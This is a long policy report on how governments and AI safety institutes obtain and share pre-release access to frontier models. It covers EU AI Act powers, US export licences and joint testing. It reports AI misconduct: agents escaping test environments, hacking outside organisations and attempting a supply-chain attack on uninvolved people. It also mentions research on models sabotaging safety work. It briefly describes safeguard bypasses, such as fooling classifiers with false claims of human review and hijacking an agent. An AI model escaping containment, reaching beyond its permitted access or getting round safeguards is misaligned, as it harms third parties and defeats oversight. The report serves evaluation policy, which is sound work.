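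Less is known about Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) invites organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes. That looks more open than the launch of Mythos 5.1, which only US organisations could use. METR again contributed a report on the model's capabilities, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers in a review of the system card. It remains unclear whether UK AISI tested either model before release, and therefore whether it has regained the access to Anthropic's models that it lost in September.

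A tester who gets access late can miss the chance to report problems while the developer is still changing the model. SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests to help evade screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request in the test.

Even if permission is restored, US-first review could leave UK AISI very little time. SecureBio took 18 days from getting access to finishing its report. If US agencies used their full 30 days before anyone else could start, and UK AISI then took as long as SecureBio, a developer would have to hand over the model about seven weeks before launch. OpenAI was still supplying updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra 11 days before its launch. Unless the two governments tested the model at the same time, a developer in a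 hurry would be more likely to shorten the British tests than to delay the release.

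## The European Union's right to evaluate models and US control of access

UK AISI needs developers' permission to test their models, and it lost access to Mythos 5.1 without anyone breaking a rule. The European Commission has a legal right to evaluate models on the EU market and can fine a developer that refuses. But EU law does not bind the US government, which may forbid the developer to provide access. In 2026, the EU got access to Mythos 5 only after months of talks with Anthropic and the White House.

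### What the Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, and stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Companies that put such models on the EU market, called providers, must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission began enforcing them a year later. For models already on the market when the duties began, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

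The Commission would usually start by requesting documents. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, it can request the technical documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for misleading answers.

The European Commission's *Article 92* page sets out when the AI Office may test a model itself. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may then evaluate a model to check compliance if the documents were insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Only compliance checks require that the documents were insufficient, so the Office could test a frontier model for systemic risks without reviewing documents first.

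Article 92 allows the Commission to request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) are much more specific and took effect on 10 August. The Commission may ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while using it. It may also ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have. The developer may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to stop logging what the evaluators do. No evaluator that relies on voluntary access is known to have terms this good.

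The Act seems to list an interface and source code only as examples of appropriate means, since source code without the weights would tell an evaluator little about what a model can do. The Commission would rely on this reading to defend the regulation. A developer might argue that the regulation goes beyond the Act, because the Act mentions source code but not weights, and lets the Commission set "detailed arrangements" for evaluations but not create new powers.

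The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, either through an open call or directly from the scientific panel. It must consider whether an expert has had contracts with any model provider in at least the previous 12 months. This requirement could count against some of the most experienced testers, because they got their experience by working with developers. A developer may object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

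A developer can be fined for refusing access even if its model turns out to be safe. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a developer that acted intentionally or negligently up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In urgent cases, if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings, for example by keeping a model off the market.

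The Digital Omnibus on AI has since amended parts of the Act, but the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no changes to Articles 91, 92 or 101.

### How the Commission must protect what it receives

The Act requires the Commission to keep information confidential, regardless of any contract with the developer. *Article 78*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as public and national security interests. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it.

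Outside experts have the same duties, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them. The experts must also comply with Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which binds EU officials to professional secrecy. These provisions partly address a developer's concern about losing the protection of the US Trade Secrets Act, but none of them provides for a prison sentence for leaks.

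Developers may worry more that a rival's advisers could read their documents in a fining case. The accused company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the Commission's whole file without redactions, under strict terms of disclosure, and that file may include another developer's documents. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document if the likely harm from disclosing it outweighs its importance to the defence.

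Article 78 also lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities in non-EU countries if it has a confidentiality arrangement with them that guarantees adequate protection. Unlike NIST's standard agreement, the article does not require the developer's consent. But neither UK AISI nor CAISI is a regulator, and an international evaluator would not be a national authority. The Commission would probably need another legal basis, or the developer's agreement, to send them anything confidential.

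### Models that are not on the EU market

The Commission's rights generally begin much later than a national testing institute's access. A provider's duties apply once its model is on the EU market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97*. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens when the model is first made available in the EU, whether through an interface, a download, a cloud service or an app. The Commission therefore normally has no right to evaluate a model that its developer is still testing or offers only to American customers. It may still know that the model exists, because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the computing threshold, or once the developer knows that it will.

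It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that a developer uses only internally. The guidelines count internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. Recital 97 says that systemic-risk models should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) likewise excludes them from the exception for internal use. But Recital 97 also leaves out models that a developer uses solely for research, development and prototyping before release. An unreleased model that writes code for a company's European products could plausibly be either covered or excluded.

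Even in a restricted release, giving a model to one European bank may be enough to put it on the EU market. The Commission had a good argument that it could evaluate Mythos 5, because Fable 5, which was on sale to Europeans, was built on the same underlying model. The argument is much weaker for the original Mythos preview, which mostly went to American companies. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

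### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

The Act also requires developers to evaluate systemic-risk models themselves, and the voluntary Code of Practice gives them one way to show they have complied. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the Code specifies how to involve external evaluators. These evaluators work with the developer and are separate from any experts the Commission appoints. The AI Office wants them to be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a draft system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence.

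The AI Office is also considering "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who would have employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a January 2027 workshop on the idea. Embedded evaluators could also evaluate models used only inside the company, which the Commission may be unable to do under Article 92. The workshop will discuss whether they could publish what access the developer refused, and on what grounds a developer could redact or delay a report.

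The Code may do less for foreign evaluators than for evaluation in general. A developer could hire a qualified American group working in the United States to test its model without any European seeing it, unless the AI Office's criteria end up ruling this out.

### The negotiations over Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the European Commission had no enforcement powers and had to ask for access. The company limited the preview to a small group of mainly American companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase, and to some government agencies. By 11 May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic and still had no access, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026).

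OpenAI was more forthcoming. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs its work with governments, wrote to the Commission that week to offer access to its new cybersecurity model. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, says OpenAI was positioning itself as an alternative to Anthropic. The offer gave the EU a powerful model to work with, but the EU could not use it to learn what Mythos could do.

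Anthropic may have had its own reasons to hold back. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, told Schaefer that UK AISI had a proven track record while the EU AI Office was "an unknown quantity", so the company might have been trying to reduce leaks and bureaucracy. The US government also opposed wider access on security grounds. Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported on 28 May that a final decision on EU access would likely require approval, presumably from the US government. Commission officials were due to meet the company in San Francisco that day.

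Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in May that the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos "if needed" once the AI Office's powers began in August. That promise went further than the law justified if Anthropic withheld the model from European customers.

Within days of the San Francisco visit, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA would be the first EU agency to receive Mythos. Glasswing was a programme for cyber defenders, so ENISA's membership would serve a different purpose from an AI Act evaluation.

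The licence order of 12 June interrupted this plan. According to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026), the Commission raised the matter with the White House. The article lists ENISA among the organisations that lost access, but ENISA probably did not have access yet. On 1 July, the day after the order ended, the Commission said that Anthropic's invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access" and promised to intensify its talks with the company, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

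The EU's action plan on AI and cybersecurity, published the following week, consisted mostly of recommendations and still relied on negotiated access to American models, according to Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026). Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office, told a parliamentary hearing on 14 July that the plan included a blueprint for organising access and choosing trusted users. At the same hearing, members of the European Parliament pressed an Anthropic employee, Donny Greenberg, about Europe's dependence on foreign AI. According to White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*, Greenberg said the company was working with the US government on a framework that would give customers and governments abroad more predictability.

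ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September. Regnier announced on September 10 that the agency was testing it and had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Euronews reported that the agency had waited three months since Mythos 5's release to selected partners. By then, Anthropic had released its successor, Mythos 5.1.

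Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic". The Commission's new powers may have helped, since they had taken effect less than six weeks earlier, but nothing public suggests that it used them to get the model. The US order had to end first. It is unknown whether ENISA is allowed to pass its findings to the AI Office.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission first used its enforcement powers in late August, when it sent some leading developers formal requests for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked how they protected their models from theft, how much access they gave external evaluators, and what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, did not name the companies. The Commission did not send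 requests to some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

In October, attention turned to two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The scientific panel contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had breached containment, any effects on the EU, and the changes the companies had made since.

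These requests raised the question of whether the Act covers models in testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats this question as a test of the law's limits. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays that comment and the reply of an anonymous Commission official, who said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could if a model escaped and affected the EU market.

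Scannell has the stronger case on the text, because an escape is not an ordinary way of making a product available. But the Commission may not need to win that argument. Both companies already have models on the EU market, so it can ask whether their security and risk assessments for those models are adequate, and the escapes are relevant evidence. This would not give it a right to test an escaped model that the developer never released.

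The Commission has not publicly made a formal demand for access to a model under Article 92, its strongest power over access. No fine has become public either, nor has any finding that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the Act.

### If a developer needs a US licence to obey the Commission

Suppose an American developer sells a frontier model in the EU. The Commission orders the developer to provide, within 30 days, a login to a version without safeguards and a way to inspect the weights. The Commerce Department then tells the developer, as it told Anthropic in June, that the developer needs a licence before any foreign person may use the model.

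The developer could probably still send the Commission its test scores and many of its documents. Giving the weights to officials in Brussels would be an export, so the letter would clearly apply. It is less clear that the letter would cover giving them a login, because whether remote use is an export is disputed, but a cautious developer would wait for a licence. Having the officials test the model in California would not avoid the restriction if the letter covered foreign nationals inside the United States, as the June letter did.

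The developer can apply for a licence and ask the Commission for more time, which the Commission may grant if the request is reasoned and made before the deadline expires. Even a licence might not resolve the conflict. The Commerce Department could require the developer to log every query, but the Commission can demand that logging be switched off. The licence could also forbid the Commission to pass on the weights, when it may want experts in several countries to examine the model.

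The developer could also propose a tester who would not need a licence, such as a US citizen working at its American office. The tester would send the Commission only scores and general findings. The procedural rules do not mention nationality, but the Commission would have to appoint the expert, consider the expert's recent contracts with developers, and accept that its own staff could not repeat the tests, which would be a large concession for a regulator with a right to direct access.

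If the developer obeyed the Commission without a licence, it would risk prosecution at home. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a wilful violation can lead to a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum that rises with inflation, whichever is higher. The Commerce Department can also take away a company's right to export. If officials treat foreign subscriptions as exports, losing that right could cost a developer far more than the fine.

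If the developer obeyed the US restriction instead, it could face the EU fine. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Articles 92 and 101 have no exception for companies whose own government forbids them to comply. The developer could argue that it did not act intentionally or negligently, but it would have known that it was withholding access. It would have a better argument that a large fine is disproportionate, especially if it had applied promptly for a licence and offered everything it lawfully could. A developer that had lobbied for the US restriction would have a much weaker case.

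A provider that leaves the EU market might still be subject to the Act. The Act defines placing on the market as first making a model available there, and a later withdrawal does not undo that. The Commission has five years to impose a fine for past conduct, and each formal request restarts the period, normally up to a limit of ten years. Withdrawal would, however, remove much of the practical reason for the evaluation.

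The developer could challenge the licence requirement in an American court, the Commission's demand in the EU courts, or both. The outcomes would be hard to predict because no US court has ruled on the legal theory behind the June order, and no EU court has decided whether the Commission may demand weights or whether a foreign prohibition excuses a developer that withholds them. Even if the courts on both sides applied their own law correctly, the developer could still have two incompatible duties.

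The two governments would more likely settle the matter themselves, as they tried to in June. The Commission "may" fine a developer but does not have to, and the Commerce Department can license the Commission alone without opening the model to other foreigners. Each side would also have some leverage. The Commission might keep an American product off the European market if the lack of access pointed to an urgent risk, and Washington could attach terms to access that the Commission would rather not accept.

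## Passing on test results without passing on access

If a licence order or a White House request prevents an evaluator from accessing a model, another institute's test results may be the best substitute. Sharing results usually involves fewer legal obstacles than sharing a login or model weights. But results can range from one sentence to thousands of pages of logs, and how much a recipient can check depends on what it gets.

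### From a headline to a working attack

The least an institute can share is a headline finding, such as UK AISI's conclusion in 2024 that testers could routinely get round the safeguards on a Claude model. Another evaluator can compare this with what it knows about similar models and decide whether to ask for more. But it cannot tell from the finding alone how hard the testers tried or what they counted as success. Institutes sometimes withhold even the headline finding. UK AISI, for example, published none of its biology findings from the two joint tests it ran with CAISI in 2024.

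A recipient that has the scores and knows the number of tasks and attempts can work out the margin of error. An average score doesn't show which tasks the model solved, though, and an institute might withhold that breakdown if attackers could learn from it what the model does best.

With the methods and test questions, the recipient can judge whether the test measures what the institute claims. It can also check the set-up without access to the unreleased model, because institutes often run the same test on models already on sale. If the recipient repeats the test on one of those and gets about the same score, it has some reason to trust the score for the unreleased model. But institutes tend to guard the questions. In 2024 UK AISI kept 32 of its 47 cyber tasks private, partly so that they would not end up in a model's training data.

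Transcripts show why a model failed a test, whereas a score looks the same whether the model lacked the ability, refused, gave the right answer in the wrong format or ran into broken software. An institute may have to cut hazardous passages before sharing a transcript, which may already be missing some of the model's reasoning. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5.

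The most sensitive material is the detail of how to exploit a weakness, such as the exact prompts that defeat a safeguard. A recipient can try the same attack on other developers' models, which may have the same flaw. But the recipient needs access to the model that the first institute tested to confirm the original finding or check that the developer has fixed the weakness.

### The joint tests of 2024

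On 1 April 2024, the British and American governments agreed on a memorandum about their two institutes. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluation and to perform at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They also intended to share information across all their activities, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". A developer's contract with one institute could therefore still prevent that institute from sharing information with the other.

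Within three months, UK AISI tested Anthropic's original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its June release and gave the results to CAISI, then known as US AISI, according to an Anthropic blog post quoted by MeriTalk. CAISI had no testing agreement with Anthropic until August. This is the clearest public case of an institute receiving results on a model that it probably could not test itself before release. Anthropic announced the sharing, so it presumably had no objection. Nobody has published what UK AISI sent, which could have been a few headline findings or a full set of transcripts.

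From August, CAISI had its own access to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and the two institutes began testing side by side. They started with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October. The technical report on that model by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covers biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. The institutes then tested OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December, on the same subjects except safeguards.

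Each institute ran its own tests, although they called the testing joint and worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. CAISI mostly used public benchmarks, while UK AISI relied more on tasks it had developed privately. Neither repeated the other's tests, so a mistake in one institute's score would not necessarily have shown up in the other's.

The main scores come from two public NIST summaries, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The figures in brackets are for the best comparison model in each test.

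| Test | Run by | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 public cyber challenges | CAISI | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| "Apprentice" level cyber tasks | UK AISI | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Improving machine-learning models | CAISI | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

On the cyber tests, a model got credit for a task if it succeeded in any of ten attempts. On the machine-learning test, 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant matching the best human result. Many of the score gaps are small given the number of tasks. The clearest gain was o1's on the public cyber challenges, where it solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. Both institutes also got past Claude's safeguards, CAISI with public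 jailbreaks and UK AISI with a mix of public and private ones.

Before the model's public release, both institutes had access to it for a limited period and gave the developer their findings. The Claude report refers to the institutes' "agreements with leading AI companies", and nothing public suggests that either institute passed its login to the other. The joint tests therefore show only that two institutes with their own access can cooperate closely.

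CAISI shared transcripts of o1's cyber tests within the US government. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read them and commented on how realistic the tasks were. It is unclear whether UK AISI saw the same transcripts. OpenAI mentioned the two institutes' tests in its safety report on o1 but left out their results, so outsiders had to rely on what the institutes published.

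### Separate access in 2025 and since

By 2025 the institutes were working with developers for months at a time, often on different problems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

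UK AISI meanwhile attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger, and turned off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts. OpenAI's account says UK AISI had this access and does not mention CAISI receiving any of it.

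Anthropic also dealt with each institute separately, under what its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) calls "respective agreements". Both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic gave government testers models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded and let them see the classifiers' scores directly. NIST calls this work a partnership with UK AISI, but the public accounts do not show how much detail the institutes exchanged.

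The companies published much less than they had learned. For example, Anthropic disclosed that testers had fooled early classifiers by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content, and that the company had since patched the weakness. A foreign institute could use this to design a similar test for other models, but it could not check whether the patch worked, because Anthropic published neither the prompts nor the scores before and after the fix.

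UK AISI has continued to publish results from pre-release access. In April 2026, Souly and colleagues described tests of whether models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company. One of the four models was a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic had released the final version by the time the paper came out. Any institute could read the methods and findings without a special arrangement. If reports that officials told CAISI to stop publishing are right, American results have become scarcer.

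### The international network's exercises

The international network of institutes has run three joint testing exercises. For the first, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran public benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights anyone can download. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the institutes' scores on a set of grade-school maths problems differed by more than five percentage points, although their methods were very similar.

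The three institutes shared code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that the differences came from how their software extracted the final answer and how much text they let the model write. They could not have identified these causes from the scores alone. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. On a reading test, the institutes deliberately used different instructions, and their scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7 out of 100.

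The second exercise, in February 2025, tested two more open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Singapore ran the tests in every language. Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin, and other members helped translate the questions and judge the answers. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) found that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and that protection against jailbreaks was the weakest of the five kinds they tested. They named the two models but did not reveal which model received which scores. The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, with more than 130,000 prompts and 40 tasks for AI agents, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

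The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents and was the first to include closed models. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It tested one open and one closed model as agents, and used another open and another closed model to judge their behaviour. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) names none of the four. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the closed agent behaved safely in at most about 57% of tasks in any language, and the open one in at most about 35%. The two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in roughly 23% and 28% of cases.

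UK AISI led the cyber part and tested two open models with Australia and the EU AI Office. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the transcripts. The agents ran into faults in their virtual machines in 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The agents could still have solved those tasks in other ways, but the faults may have lowered their scores.

That division of work is a useful precedent because it shows that a country can contribute to an evaluation by reading transcripts from a model it never ran. But with an open model, the institutes needed no developer's permission to circulate the transcripts, and the tasks came from public benchmarks. Sharing transcripts from an unreleased model would raise questions of consent and secrecy that these exercises avoided.

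The use of closed models does not prove that the network can share pre-release access either. The public reports do not identify any of the models as unreleased, and all of them may have been on sale to any customer. The reports also do not list the US institute among the participants in the second and third exercises, although it helped to lead the first. CAISI stayed in the network and hosted its members in San Diego in December 2025, according to NIST (2026).

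The exercises were mainly about methods, and open models are ideal for that because every institute can run the same copy. Their use is not evidence that the members tried and failed to share an unreleased model. It does mean that the network has not publicly shown that it can test a model whose developer restricts access.

Open models have also become better substitutes for frontier models. In 2026 UK AISI found that the leading open models performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Even four months is a serious delay for an evaluator that wants to warn governments about a model before its release.

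In April 2026, after UK AISI tested Claude Mythos, British technology secretary Liz Kendall said that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute's work, as ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* reports. She said Britain would publish best practice on evaluating models at the network's July meeting. That month the network, now known by the initials NAAIMES, published the guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Such a guide can help other institutes improve their own tests, but it does not give them access to Mythos.

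### What institutes promise one another

The 2024 memorandum between the US and the UK is relatively ambitious about sharing findings and methods. It covers information from all of the institutes' activities and includes plans for shared evaluation methods, infrastructure and processes. However, it does not commit either institute to letting the other use a model it has access to, and the only joint test it commits them to is on a publicly accessible model. It deals with company-owned information only indirectly, by making sharing subject to contracts.

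Britain and Australia signed a narrower memorandum on 25 May 2026, while Australia was still setting up its institute. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists the aims as sharing information on AI capabilities, risks and testing practice, conducting joint research, and supporting the international network. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that the institutes will share research findings and that the agreement makes staff exchanges possible.

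Neither government's description mentions access to models, logins, test transcripts or information owned by companies. That omission does not permit UK AISI to send Australia a developer's secrets, because an agreement between two governments cannot waive a company's rights under its contract with one of them.

Staff exchanges may be the most useful part of the pact for onward sharing. An Australian who joined UK AISI for six months might work on tests of an unreleased model without any file leaving London. This would depend on the developer's terms and on export rules about foreign nationals, and descriptions of the pact do not settle either point. The US-UK memorandum also mentioned exchanges, but only as something the institutes would explore.

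The network has promised less than either pair, since it lets each member decide which findings to share. A new international evaluator would probably find methods easiest to get, findings harder, and access hardest.

### Checking a score with only a summary

An international evaluator with only NIST's public summary of the o1 test would learn that o1 solved 36% of UK AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, compared with 46% for the best older model. The full suite had 47 tasks, but the summary does not give the number at apprentice level. The evaluator might conclude that o1 was worse at hacking than a model already on sale.

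The evaluator could avoid that mistake by asking for the number of tasks. The full o1 report, also by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), lists 13. With so few tasks, one standard error is about 14 percentage points for each model, so a ten-point gap is very weak evidence of a difference. NIST warns that small differences may fall within the margin of error, but the evaluator could not calculate that margin from the summary alone.

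The 36% score also doesn't match the number of tasks. A model that solves four of 13 tasks scores 31%, and one that solves five scores 38%. Unless UK AISI weighted the tasks in a way it didn't explain, either the score or the number of tasks is wrong. The full report also gives two different scores for o1. Its list of main cyber findings gives 46%, equal to the best older model, while the detailed results give 36%.

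The 46% figure is probably right, because solving six of 13 tasks gives a score of 46%. The detailed results also give 36% as o1's score on a subset of the apprentice-level tasks that tests vulnerability finding, so someone may have copied that figure into the wrong place. If so, o1 tied with the older model. A list of the tasks each model solved would show which figure is correct without revealing any exploits.

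The evaluator could also compare the o1 summary with the Claude summary from a month earlier. In November, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36% on the apprentice-level tasks, the highest score UK AISI had reported. In December, an unnamed older model scored 46%. The evaluator could not tell from the summaries alone that these were the same model. The full report identifies both as the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had gone from solving about five of 14 tasks to about six of 13. UK AISI might have rerun the tests, changed the agent software or reclassified a task.

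Some errors produce plausible scores. Singapore's first maths score of 89.9% didn't look wrong until other institutes ran the same test. The evaluator would also miss a faulty virtual machine or a grader that rejected correct answers. The o1 summary discloses that the tested version had trouble using tools and that a better-optimised version might do better on many of the tests, but it gives no way to estimate how much better.

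A model may also have seen the public test questions in training. An evaluator needs separate scores for public and private tasks to look for signs of this, and neither summary includes them. UK AISI made the comparison for Claude in the full report and found slightly lower scores on the private tasks. That could mean Claude had seen some of the public ones, but there were too few tasks to be sure.

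Finally, the evaluator cannot detect a finding that the institute omits without saying so. In the o1 summary, NIST stated that UK AISI was not publishing its biology results. Without that statement, an evaluator could not have known whether UK AISI had run no biology tests, had found nothing worrying, or had decided not to share its findings.

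## The arguments for and against restricting onward sharing

An evaluator that receives only a summary may miss an error or omission, but the institute may have good reasons to send nothing more. Officials and researchers have defended restriction publicly, though usually in only a sentence or two. The numbered premises below are reconstructions of their apparent reasoning, as are any unattributed replies.

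### Security

Thurnherr stresses theft and misuse. The Commerce Department's June order on Anthropic cited a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. A fuller version of the argument would be:

1. What an evaluator receives would be useful to a thief, a spy or an attacker.
2. Each added recipient brings more people, accounts and machines that can fail.
3. Precautions on the recipient's side cannot make the added risk acceptable.
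4. An institute should therefore pass nothing on by default.

Some shared material would be more useful to a thief than other material. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on 39 experts to rate the risks of different kinds of access. It rates the risk of model theft as high when evaluators can read a model's internals and medium when they can only query it. It gives querying and access to evaluation results the lowest ratings overall, although it rates the risk of accidentally exposing sensitive results as high. These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements. Google supported the project, which covered private evaluators but not government institutes.

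A rival can use ordinary queries to copy some of a model's abilities, though not its weights, by training a weaker model on the stronger model's answers. This is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of doing this with over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anyone with a subscription can attempt the same, so an institute's access adds to the danger mainly before release, or when it includes raw reasoning or word probabilities that customers cannot see.

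Approved outsiders have leaked models before. Hurel and colleagues recount that Meta gave researchers its LLaMA model, including its weights, in 2023, and the full model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In April 2026, a few members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they used the credentials of a member who worked for an evaluation contractor. According to Fortune (2026), they guessed where the model was hosted from information leaked in an earlier breach. They reportedly launched no cyberattacks, and Anthropic saw no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

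The Mythos case shows that an evaluator can be the weak point, but this one was a contractor that Anthropic had already let in. The risk added by an allied institute depends on how likely it is to leak compared with existing recipients. In June the US government allowed more than 100 companies and institutions to use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). If each of 100 recipients had a 0.1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 9.5%. Adding another recipient of the same kind would raise it to 9.6%, and adding one ten times as likely to leak would instead raise it to about 10.4%. The 0.1% is invented, but the proportions would be similar for any small probability.

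A leak from an institute could do more harm than a leak from a bank if the institute has a version of the model without safeguards, and spies would have more reason to target the institute. This is a better argument for limiting what the institute gets than for excluding it. The case for sharing also looks weaker when an evaluator has staff from dozens of countries, some of them rivals of the United States.

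Testing can cause harm without any leak. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an accident during one of UK AISI's own cyber tests in July. The model attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust, on real people uninvolved in the test. More testers could mean more such accidents. But The Next Web reports that Anthropic has reviewed four other incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet from supposedly closed tests, so excluding foreign testers would not remove this danger.

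Nobody has published figures on how well precautions work in this setting. The argument for restricting onward sharing is strongest for model weights and for the exact prompts that bypass a safeguard the developer has not yet fixed, and weak for test scores and margins of error.

### Cooperation

Thurnherr has made the main published case for this argument:

1. American and British institutes depend on developers to give them access voluntarily.
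2. Developers do so only if they control who else receives the model and the findings.
3. An institute that shared without consent would get less access next time.
4. Institutes should therefore not share without consent.

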